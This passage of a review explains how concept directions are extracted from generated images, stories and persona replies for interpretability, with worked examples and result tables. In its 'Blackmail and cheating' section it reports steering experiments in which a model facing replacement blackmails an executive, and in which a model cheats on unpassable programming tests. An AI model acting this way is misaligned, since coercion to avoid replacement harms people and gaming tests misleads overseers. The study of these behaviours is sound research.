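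If the photographed direction is correct, a cosine of 0.54 means that the generated direction has a stray component about 1.6 times as large as its concept component. The harm depends on what the stray component is. If it is a rendering style that no photograph has, it adds about the same amount to every photograph's score, so their ranking doesn't change and the direction can still detect the concept. If it is a colour or a background, it varies between photographs and will rank them incorrectly. Steering with the direction would add the stray component in either case. Measuring AUROC on labelled photographs would distinguish the two cases, but Astolfi and colleagues did not measure it.

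They measured how important each concept was to a related class, using a variant of TCAV that accounts for the size of the influence. Replacing photographs of the concept with generated pictures changed the importance by about 0.04 on average. This was more than the change from using GPT-Image-1 to edit the concept out of the class photographs, for example by removing the grass around a golf ball. The edits lowered the importance by an average of 0.031 when the concept's direction was computed from photographs, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 when it was computed from generated pictures.

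These averages include some odd pairs, such as asparagus with stone walls and tattoos with zebras, where removing the concept should change little. The edited photographs may also have picked up GPT-Image-1's style, which could keep a generated direction's score high. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) uses a design that could help separate style from content. It generates a second image for each photograph, either from a list of the photograph's objects or from both the list and the photograph, and compares the network's activations on the two images. When the generated image keeps the photograph's layout, any remaining difference in activations is more likely to come from the rendering.

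### High accuracy without the concept

All these comparisons treat the photographed direction as the standard, but it can be wrong too. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this by building concept directions from a probe's mistakes. For "horse", the procedure on a ResNet50 was as follows:

1. Train a probe on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more photographs without horses until it has mistaken 50 of them for horses.
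3. Train a second probe to tell these 50 mistakes from the original 50 photographs without horses.
4. Test both probes on new photographs, half of them with horses.

The second probe's training data contains no horses. Over 148 concepts, the ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the probes built from mistakes 74%, against 50% for guessing. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together.

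Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations, such as fields behind horses. The 74% probably overstates the role of backgrounds, because a cow that the probe mistakes for a horse also has four legs and a coat. The first probe also chose the second one's training examples, so we should expect some agreement between them. Still, the experiment shows that a probe can be nearly as accurate as usual without learning what distinguishes horses from things that resemble them or appear near them.

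The paper proposes three kinds of alignment metric to use alongside accuracy. Hard accuracy is accuracy on test photographs whose backgrounds have been swapped for random ones without the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little a harmless change to the picture, such as flipping it, moves the activations along the concept direction:

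*R* = 1 − average of |*v · Δz*| / ‖*Δz*‖

Here *Δz* is the resulting change in the activations. The last column of the table gives *R* for swapped backgrounds.

| Direction | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Trained to match object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
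| Linear classifier, ignoring position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Outlines, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |

On pictures with new backgrounds, the ordinary probes did little better than guessing. Part of the drop may come from showing objects in scenes where they would not normally be photographed. The robustness metric is less informative, because even a random direction would score close to 1. In a high-dimensional space, such a direction is nearly perpendicular to most changes.

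The directions still had some meaning. Moving a photograph's activations along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for most other classes.

A generator could reduce the problem by drawing fields without horses and horses on beaches, but a plain request for "a horse" is likely to produce one in the usual field. The difference of means, which Pahde et al. favour, has a drawback here. If 99 of 100 example pictures contain grass, the one exception hardly changes the result, whereas a classifier can learn from it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that classifiers kept improving with more training pictures but the difference of means did not.

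### Testing a label that someone has given a unit

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, use generated pictures to test a unit's label instead of finding a direction. They generate pictures from the label and compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on a control set of varied photographs. One score is the AUROC, which measures how well the activations separate the generated pictures from the control photographs. The other is the difference between the two mean activations, divided by the standard deviation for the control photographs. If the means are 9 for the generated pictures and 3 for the control photographs, and the standard deviation is 2, the score is 3.

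The team first tried the method on units in the output layer, where the correct label is the class name. Across four networks, correct labels had an average AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels 0.44 to 0.49. The low scores for random labels show that the generator's style does not activate these units by itself. But class units are an easy case, because they were trained to respond to named objects.

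Units inside a network have no known correct labels, so the team compared three labelling methods. In a ResNet50, the average AUROC was 0.96 for labels from INVERT, 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.44 for MILAN. INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUROC.

A high score doesn't show that a label is complete. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, and someone labels it "dalmatian". ImageNet has 117 dog breeds among its 1,000 classes, so the generated dalmatians will excite the unit more than 88.3% of the control photographs do, and more than the other 11.7% about half the time. The AUROC is 0.883 + 0.117/2, or about 0.94, which is close to the best averages in the benchmark. A good test would also include pictures that the label excludes but that might excite the unit anyway, such as other breeds.

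CoSy is still used as a benchmark. *LINE* (2026) generates pictures to find labels for units, then scores the labels with CoSy. If both steps use similar generators, an error in how they depict a concept can affect the label and the test in the same way.

### When the generator draws the concept badly

If a label fails the test, either the label or the pictures may be wrong. MILAN's labels include "white areas" and "nothing", which Kopf and colleagues note are hard for a generator to draw. They add that a good explanation should be easy to understand, so the label is partly at fault. This is fair for "nothing", but "white areas" is easy to understand and might be accurate. Similarly, all the methods scored lower in a network's early layers, either because their labels are worse there or because generators are bad at drawing an isolated edge or colour.

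Passing a test that uses bad pictures shows only that a unit responds to something in them. For example, if every picture of a bow tie shows a man in a suit, a unit that detects lapels will pass the test for bow ties.

An analyst should therefore check that the pictures show the concept before treating a failed test as evidence against the label. People can do this check, and so can a network with a class unit for the concept. A pass is more convincing if the label also passes on pictures from a second generator and on any available photographs of the concept.

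### An agent that draws its own tests

CoSy tests a fixed label, but an agent can revise the label after each experiment. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave the vision-language model GPT-4V tools for running experiments on a unit. Their system, MAIA, can look up the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most strongly, generate pictures from its own prompts, and edit them. For example, it can put a bow tie on a pet and then on a child, or add antelope horns to a horse. Changing one thing at a time comes closer to isolating a cause than comparing photographs, which usually differ in many ways.

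The team built 85 artificial units with known labels and asked people which of two descriptions fitted the true label better. These raters preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time, and to human experts' 53% of the time.

For units in trained networks, another language model used the descriptions to write two sets of image prompts, one for pictures that should excite the unit and one for neutral pictures. In the last block of a ResNet-152, MAIA's descriptions separated the two sets well, with average activations of 7.10 for the exciting pictures and 1.74 for the neutral ones, compared with 5.41 and 2.04 for MILAN's descriptions. In the first block, MAIA's averages were 0.78 and 0.69, so its descriptions predicted very little. All the test pictures were generated, so even the good results don't show that the descriptions hold for photographs.

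MAIA did better with both photographs and generated pictures than with either alone, and better with DALL-E 3 than with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the quality of the pictures limits what the agent can find out. The editing tool sometimes fails to follow instructions, especially instructions to remove something. If a bow tie stays in the picture after an edit meant to remove it, the unchanged activation could lead MAIA to conclude that bow ties don't matter. The researchers therefore instructed MAIA to request replacements instead of removals. They also warn that MAIA can show confirmation bias and draw conclusions from small samples. To limit the bias, MAIA can have a new instance of GPT-4V, which isn't given the hypothesis, describe the pictures.

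Newer systems still use this approach. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools with more recent models, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label the concepts it finds in a network.

One experiment tested whether MAIA's conclusions were useful beyond the images it had generated. A network had learned to classify four dog breeds from images in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background, and the test images paired breeds and backgrounds differently. From 50 informative units, MAIA chose 22 that it judged to respond to a breed regardless of background. A classifier using only those units was 83.7% accurate on the test images, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 75.7% for 22 units chosen by a standard statistical method. However, the dog images were also synthetic.

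## Extracting a concept from examples a language model wrote

Written stories can express concepts that are hard to draw, such as desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues used such stories to look for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They make claims about how the model represents emotions and how these representations affect its behaviour, not about whether it feels anything.

### From stories to a vector

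The researchers chose 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They had Claude write 12 stories of about a paragraph each for every combination, or 205,200 in all. They asked for a character feeling the emotion but banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, because the activations might otherwise reflect little more than the word itself. In one "desperate" story, a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his games console to a pawn shop. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories conveyed the emotion.

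They then ran the stories through the same model. Let *aₜ(x)* be the activation at token *t* of story *x*, usually at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. The vector for an emotion *e* takes four steps:

1. Average within each story, starting at the 50th token: *h(x)* = mean of *aₜ(x)* over *t* ≥ 50
2. Average over the 1,200 stories for the emotion: *μₑ* = mean of *h(x)*
3. Subtract the average over all 171 emotions: *vₑ* = *μₑ* − mean of *μₖ*
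4. Remove the directions *uⱼ* along which neutral dialogues vary most: *wₑ* = *vₑ* − Σⱼ (*vₑ · uⱼ*) *uⱼ*

The average starts at the 50th token because a story needs a few sentences to make the emotion apparent. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which applies a similar recipe to Llama-3.1-8B, gives a different reason: early tokens can reflect the prompt's format. Averaging over many stories reduces the influence of individual names and plot details. The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics, so the topics contribute about equally to every mean, and the subtraction in step 3 largely cancels them.

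Step 3 is a difference of means, apart from a constant factor:

*vₑ* = (170/171) · (*μₑ* − mean of *μₖ* over the other 170 emotions)

The counterexamples for "happy" are therefore stories about other emotions rather than unemotional texts, so whatever all emotional stories have in common also cancels out. The 171 vectors also add up to zero, so any text's scores on them add up to zero unless someone rescales the vectors individually. A high score for "happy" means a text is closer to happiness than to the average emotion on the list, and a score of zero doesn't mean the text is free of emotion.

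For step 4, Claude wrote emotionally neutral dialogues about programming, facts and practical tasks. The team found the principal components of the activations on these dialogues, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much of the variance they explain. They then removed enough of these components from *vₑ* to account for half the variance. Differences between neutral dialogues can't come from emotion, so the activation along a vector that overlaps with those directions will vary for unrelated reasons. If *vₑ* is (3, 4) and the neutral dialogues vary only along the first axis, the result is (0, 4). This step could also remove part of the emotion if the model represents it along the same directions. It mainly reduced token-to-token noise, and the main findings held without it.

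### Why the counterexamples should come from the same generator

Suppose that the first number of an activation measures desperation and the second measures how much a text has the style of generated prose. Generated desperate stories average (1, 3), and the analyst can use either natural or generated texts as counterexamples:

| Counterexamples | Their mean | Concept direction | Score of a desperate human text at (1, 0) | Score of a calm generated text at (0, 3) |
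|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | (0, 0) | (1, 3) | 1 | 9 |
| Generated | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |

With natural counterexamples, the direction mostly captures style and ranks the calm generated text far above the desperate human one. Testing on new examples from the same two sources would not reveal the problem, because the generated desperate stories would score about 10 and the calm natural texts about 0, giving a nearly perfect AUROC.

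Generated counterexamples cancel only the style that both sets share. If desperate stories average 4 on the style axis and the counterexamples average 3, the direction is (1, 1), which still includes style. Claude also tends to repeat certain details for particular emotions. In two of the five published examples for "surprised", someone's jaw goes slack, and in two of the five for "nervous", someone wipes sweaty palms on their jeans. People use these details too, but if Claude uses them more often, the vectors will give them too much weight. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which repeats the method with new stories by Claude, accordingly describes its results as being about emotion "as Claude renders it in fiction".

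Matching the examples more closely removes some of these differences. For each of five personality traits, *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences that express opposite ends of the trait but match in length, topic and sentence structure. Another precaution is to have two models write separate sets of stories, as in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), and compare the results.

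### Tests on text outside the stories

Sofroniew and colleagues ran the vectors over large collections of documents and chats, including parts of the Pile, and found that the passages with the strongest responses illustrated the expected emotions. Because the emotion word determined in advance what the passages should show, this is better evidence than a pattern that someone notices afterwards. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns of that kind even for random directions.

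The highest-scoring passages show what a high score means, but not how many true cases the vector misses. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages that express desperation, and a researcher reads the 50 passages with the highest scores. All 50 may express desperation even if the other 950 score no higher than neutral text. To estimate how many the vector misses, the researcher would have to label passages chosen without regard to their scores.

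Even so, this test can reveal a bad definition. The team also looked for a lasting representation of a speaker's emotion that would be present even when the speaker didn't express it. They generated dialogues in five kinds of situation and trained a classifier to distinguish 15 emotions using the model's activations. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it was right 71% to 83% of the time in four of the situations, and 39% of the time in the fifth, where the speaker felt an emotion but talked about a neutral topic. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. But in natural documents, even the passages with the highest activations had very low ones, and these passages were "notably messy", with little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

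The team tested the story vectors on 12 user messages they wrote to suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone whose dog died that morning. They measured the activations just before the model's reply, and the vector for the intended emotion generally responded strongly. The "loving" vector responded to all 12 messages, which the researchers link to Claude's tendency to reply with empathy.

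The "loving" result suggests that the vectors may track the coming reply more than the user's feelings. To test this, the team wrote eight messages to which the assistant should respond with a different emotion from the user's. Scores during the reply correlated at 0.87 with scores just before it, but at 0.59 with scores at the end of the user's message. The vectors seem to represent whichever emotion matters for the text the model is about to produce. Using the "afraid" score just before the reply to find frightened users could therefore miss those whom the model is about to reassure.

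The vectors could be responding to individual words in these messages, since a word like "eviction" is itself associated with desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore also used templates in which only a number changes, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" score increased and the "calm" score fell. In a similar message with either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, the early layers showed no clear difference, but in later layers the "terrified" score was higher for the larger dose. The score must therefore depend on what the number means in context.

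Negation had a comparable effect. "Feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion produced similar scores at the emotion word in early layers, but by the late layers the score for the negated version was almost zero. These tests show that the vectors can respond to meaning, but a few templates can't show how reliably they do so in ordinary text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that even fixed word vectors that ignore context can sort such stories by emotion fairly well. This makes tests that keep the wording nearly constant especially useful.

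### Preferences

The team next tested whether the vectors were related to the model's choices. They had Claude choose between activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs from a list of 64, and turned the choices into chess-style Elo ratings. "Be trusted with something important to someone" had a rating of 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded each vector's score on the words describing the activity. Across the activities, the ratings correlated at 0.71 with the "blissful" score and −0.74 with the "hostile" score.

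This shows that the vectors carry information about the model's choices, but not that they isolate bliss or hostility. The more pleasant a language model rated an emotion, the more strongly its vector tended to correlate with preference (0.76), so a vector for pleasantness in general might have done just as well. Some scores are also odd. "Work on something you find genuinely boring" scored 0.023 for "blissful", more than twice as much as being trusted with something important, although the model rated the boring work far lower.

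To test whether the vectors affect the choices, the team steered with them on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the earlier correlation between score and preference. The scores predicted preferences about equally well at every layer, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

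Part of the shift in ratings may come from the model losing track of the activity it was asked to rate. The steering strength was 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as a typical activation at that layer. The team also steered the model toward bliss and asked it to describe what it is like to defraud elderly people. At a strength of 0.3, it called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud.

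### Blackmail and cheating

The researchers used much weaker steering to test more complicated behaviour. In one scenario, the model runs a company's email system and learns that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The team tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version too often recognises that this is a test. At a strength of 0.05, steering had the following effects:

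| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Pleasantness alone can't explain these results, since steering toward either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common. With steering toward anger, blackmail was most common at a strength of about 0.025 and declined beyond that. In one run at 0.1, the model angrily told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

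The team found a similar pattern on seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As the strength of the "desperate" vector increased from −0.1 to 0.1, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same change for "calm" reduced that share from about 65% to about 10%. Steering toward desperation sometimes led to cheating with no sign of emotion in the model's written reasoning.

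The vectors might also contain plots and characters from the stories. To check, the researchers steered the model with 12 of the vectors and asked it, "What just happened?" The model still replied that it had no context and didn't invent events, though its tone sometimes fitted the emotion.

This is good evidence that the "desperate" and "calm" directions influence behaviour in ways that match their names. It doesn't show how well the directions detect desperation or calm in natural text, or whether the steered activations resemble any that occur without steering.

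### One emotion word, several vectors

The result also depends on what the prompt asks for. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and displays another. For example, someone who is privately desperate after losing a promotion discusses it calmly with a colleague. They collected 100 dialogues for each of the 210 such combinations of 15 emotions, then computed a vector for each hidden emotion much as they had for the stories.

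Each hidden-emotion vector has very little similarity to the story vector for the same emotion. In natural text, the hidden-emotion vector for "angry" responds to passages in which people say that they are not angry or that everything is fine. When the researchers steered toward the hidden-fear vector, a character under a death threat said "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." They concluded that these vectors represent the "deflection" of an emotion rather than the emotion itself. Steering with them had little or no effect on blackmail.

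The natural passages showed that "anger vector" would have been the wrong label for the result, though an analyst who had made only these dialogues could easily have chosen it.

In dialogues, the model also uses nearly perpendicular directions for the speaker's emotion and the other person's. The story vectors are more similar to the speaker vectors than to the other person's. Over about 6,300 transcripts, scores from the story vectors and the speaker vectors had an average correlation of 0.65, so they overlap considerably but aren't interchangeable.

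### Persona vectors

In the emotion study, the model reads about characters. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, come from the model's own replies while it plays a character. They represent traits such as evil or sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, the procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. As later papers describe it, the recipe works like this:

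1. A language model turns the description into instructions that encourage the trait and instructions that discourage it.
2. The studied model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. One question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
3. A judge model scores each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the recipe, keeps only replies that score at least 50 on both.
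4. The vector is the difference of means between the remaining replies that show the trait and the opposite replies, with activations averaged over each reply's tokens.

The same model answers the same questions in both conditions, so its usual style and the topics largely cancel out. The judge also filters every reply, whereas the emotion team checked only a sample of the stories. But the model performs the trait on request, so the vector may partly represent role-playing.

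Researchers mainly validate persona vectors by steering with them and having a judge model score new replies. Chen and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1-mini, against human ratings. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, tested whether the kind of text used to make a vector matters. They adapted the recipe to the open model OLMo-3-7B before its chat training, so they presented the trait through a fictional person called Alex instead of instructions to an assistant. They made "evil" vectors from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and narration, and tested each on all three. The table gives the increase in the "evil" score, which was below 2 without steering:

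| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on narration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | +11.2 | +21.5 | +6.7 |
| Dialogues | +8.8 | +18.8 | +3.7 |
| Narration | +7.7 | +25.5 | +5.8 |

Every increase except the one of 3.7 points was statistically significant, so the vectors capture more than the format of the text they came from. Replies varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations of 18 to 35 points. The vectors also depend on which kinds of evil the replies contain. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the replies using a psychological theory that distinguishes harm as a means to an end, harm for pleasure, harm in the name of an ideal and attacks prompted by wounded pride. The last two were rare, partly because of the prompts, so the vectors may represent them poorly.

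*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the recipe to 53 traits in two models. It called a trait "natural" if the model scored at least 70 for that trait before steering and steering added no more than 10 points. It called a trait "steerable" if the score before steering was below 70 and steering added at least 10 points. It called the rest "intractable".

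| Model | Steerable | Natural | Intractable | No vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28 | 24 | 1 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18 | 29 | 5 | 1 |

The steering test supports the vectors only for the steerable traits. If a model already scores 95 for "goal-oriented", even a perfect vector can't add more than 5 points, so the test can't distinguish it from a useless one. *PERSONA* (2026) found the same ceiling with "dependable". Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge, although it was also one of the models they studied. On replies from a third model, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-4.1-mini gave similar patterns of scores for the three traits they compared.

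Steering also can't show whether a persona vector detects its trait in real conversations, because it tests how the model behaves when someone adds the vector, not when the model's activations already point in that direction.

The vector for "evil" was missing because gpt-oss-20b refused to write replies showing the trait when the instructions contained that word, which left nothing to average. A more compliant model could write the replies, but the vector would then reflect how that model portrays evil.

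## Ruling out vocabulary and the generator's habits

A direction extracted from generated stories can pass many tests and still reveal little about how a model represents the concept. Desperate characters tend to have debts, lawyers and sleepless nights, so the words in a story may be enough to identify the emotion. If one model wrote all the stories, the direction may also depend on how that model usually writes about desperation. Researchers can test the role of vocabulary by repeating the analysis on the text alone, without the language model's activations, and the role of the generator by having another model write the stories.

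### Replacing activations with averaged word vectors

A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers, often 300 of them, that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word in a large collection of text. Words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Each word has a single vector for all its uses, so "sharp" has the same one in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Averaging the vectors of all the words in a text gives one vector for the whole text. The average ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same vector.

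In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz replaced a language model's activations with these averages and kept the rest of each analysis as close to the original as possible. If the averages pass a test, a language model that passes it may be relying only on associations between words. A language model that does better than the averages may have understood the text, or it may just have richer associations, because it learns from far more text and takes context into account. Static vectors therefore give a lower limit on what vocabulary alone can achieve.

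Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their emotion stories, so Barenholtz used stories from an independent replication. These were generated by a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with the original prompt, which banned the emotion word and its synonyms. They covered 12 emotions and 100 topics, and 709 remained after those that broke the ban were removed. Barenholtz computed a direction for each emotion with the original method and tested it on 188 stories about 25 topics not used to compute it. Barenholtz also computed a second set of directions without stories, by taking the static vector of each emotion word and subtracting the mean of the other eleven.

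| Static vectors | AUROC, directions from stories | Correct emotion out of 12 | AUROC, directions from emotion words | Correct emotion out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.84 | 41.5% | 0.75 | 27.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.87 | 48.4% | 0.78 | 33.0% |
| fastText | 0.88 | 51.1% | 0.80 | 31.4% |

Guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. The ban removes the word "desperate" but leaves the words that usually surround it, so it doesn't rule out vocabulary as an explanation.

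These results show that word averages can pass this kind of test. Barenholtz did not report a language model's score on the same stories, so the results don't show how much a language model would add. Qwen's stories may also be more predictable than Claude's, and 12 emotions are easier to tell apart than 171.

Barenholtz found a similar signal in human writing, using GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions. Directions computed from some of the comments had an average AUROC of 0.79 to 0.82 on others. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a close relative of one, about a quarter of the total, lowered this by only about 0.01. This shows that people's vocabulary reveals their emotions even when they don't name them, so a direction that relies on vocabulary may still be useful on natural text. It doesn't show that directions from stories work on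 comments, because these directions came from the comments themselves.

Stories in several languages can test whether a direction depends on particular words. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues generated 2,000 stories for each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as formality and casualness. The stories are in English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German. The generator wrote matching stories for the two opposites from a shared setup, to keep everything but the concept the same.

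The team computed a direction from stories in all but one language, then tested it on stories in the language left out. The median AUROC ranged from 0.997 to 0.999. Word counts learned from English, German, Spanish and Russian would be almost useless on stories in Mandarin, so the activations must contain more than a record of particular words. They could still encode word associations in a form that several languages share.

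### Where language models keep a lead

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models. They used 200 sentences, each followed by "I feel:". Half describe physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain. The other half are controls, most of which share something with pain, such as fear or a bodily sensation that doesn't hurt. Another version of the set uses rigid templates. Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static vectors of the same sentences:

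| Test | Keyword counts | Averaged word vectors | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, pain against controls, free wording | 0.73 | 0.85–0.88 | 0.91–1.00 |
| AUROC, pain against controls, templates | 0.67 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.85–0.94 |
| AUROC, pain against intense positive experiences | – | 0.66–0.71 | "separate" in all 25, no figure |
| Cosine similarity of pain and sadness directions | – | 0.10–0.19 | 0.38 on average |

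An independent review used the keyword counts to conclude that vocabulary does not explain the separation. That conclusion was premature, because static vectors close about half the gap between the keyword counts and the language models. But the language models still clearly outperform static vectors, especially at distinguishing pain from experiences that are intense but pleasant.

In the language models, the pain and fear directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.12, mostly because of the choice of controls, so the low figure is weak evidence that the pain direction is specific to pain. Some of the controls subtracted to get the pain direction describe fear, and subtracting them makes the two directions less alike. When Tagliabue and colleagues computed both directions against neutral sentences instead, the similarity rose to 0.58. Static vectors also reproduce this pattern, with the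 similarity rising from about zero to between 0.54 and 0.61.

In a later version of their paper, Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own comparison with static vectors and got similar AUROCs. They argue that separating the sentences is the easy part, but that static vectors don't reproduce the direction's other properties. For example, the pain directions from free wording and from templates have a cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language models but only 0.14 to 0.30 in static vectors.

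Another test used 420 short conversations. In the language models, conversations where the user mistreats the model scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than those where the user is suffering. With four sets of static vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30. Both kinds of conversation use similar words about suffering, so vocabulary is little help in telling who is being hurt.

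The team then rewrote 60 conversations so that the user aimed the abuse at themselves in nearly the same words, turning "You're an idiot" into "I'm an idiot". The average scores for the three kinds of abuse fell from between 0.25 and 0.70 to between −0.15 and 0.19, and at least 22 of the 25 models showed a drop for each kind. A static average of the words would barely change, so the models must be combining them. The result doesn't establish that the direction represents the model's own pain, because users who berate themselves may seem to be suffering, which lowers the score anyway. The researchers also note that the direction might track the pain of whoever is about to speak.

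Static vectors are of little use in assessing some of the evidence for the emotion vectors. The Tylenol messages differ only in the dose, and averaged word vectors can't capture what a number means in context. Static vectors also can't be used to test steering, which requires a running model. Barenholtz regards these experiments as the most promising evidence about the model itself.

Where a language model does better, Barenholtz recommends examining the kind of advantage as well as its size. In a separate analysis of place names, a probe on Llama-2-7B explained 88% of the variation in latitude, compared with 47% for GloVe. But each place's country alone would explain 96%, and within countries the probe's predictions correlated with the true latitude at only 0.35. Most of the model's lead came from assigning places to the right country. An emotion study could similarly check whether the model's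 lead comes from distinguishing grief from joy or grief from loneliness.

### Separating the reader from the writer

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and their arousal (how activated or calm they are). Terror and depression both have negative valence, but terror has high arousal and depression has low arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors differed mainly in valence and arousal. The vectors' positions on their first principal component correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and their positions on the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

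Claude had both written and read those stories. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben and colleagues separated the two roles. They had the open models Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. Both models then read both sets. The table shows the highest correlation at any layer:

| Reader | Writer | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.21 |
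| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The arousal correlations depended on which model wrote the stories, and which model read them made almost no difference. Switching from Apertus's stories to Gemma's roughly doubled the correlation for both readers. Apertus therefore did better with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the models did not each do best with their own writing. If each model had read only its own stories, the correlations would have been 0.21 for Apertus and 0.43 for Gemma, which could have led to the mistaken conclusion that Gemma represents arousal more clearly. Valence came through clearly in all four combinations of writer and reader.

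The same design can also identify differences that come from the model reading the stories. In Gemma, the valence correlation dropped from at least 0.75 at layer 16 to less than 0.14 at layer 17, whichever model had written the stories. In Apertus, it rose from about 0.1 or lower at layer 17 to above 0.7 by layer 23, again with both sets of stories.

It is unclear why the model that writes the stories matters so much for arousal. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and contain more bodily cues, but they left this for later work. Apertus's stories are also longer, averaging about 215 words compared with 144 for Gemma's. It is doubtful that the second component tracks arousal at all with Apertus's stories. A correlation of about 0.15 is statistically significant here, and 0.21 is the highest across 31 layers, so chance could produce a value close to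 it.

### Giving Claude's stories to another model

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell again used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the stories, but had a different model read them. Claude wrote 205,200 new stories to the original design, and Gemma 2 27B, a base model not trained as an assistant, read them. Over the 45 emotions with human ratings, the correlation was 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal, close to the original 0.81 and 0.66. The structure therefore doesn't depend on assistant training or on the same model writing and reading the stories.

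It may still depend on Claude as the writer, so Hollowell limits the claim to emotion in Claude's fiction and suggests repeating the extraction with stories written by a second generator or by people.

Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated, despite the close match, because the result depended on the layer and the number of emotions. With random subsets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component about two times in three. At layer 26, the second component alone correlated with arousal at 0.41, but the second and third together reached 0.71. The comparison of Apertus's and Gemma's stories considered only the second component, so it may have missed arousal that was spread over other components in the vectors from Apertus's stories.

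Hollowell also tested the role of vocabulary inside the model. Before its first layer, Gemma turns each token into a fixed vector, much like a static word vector. Emotion vectors computed from these token vectors correlated at 0.48 with valence but only 0.18 with arousal. So a good part of the valence structure is available from the words alone, while most of the arousal structure emerges as the model processes them.

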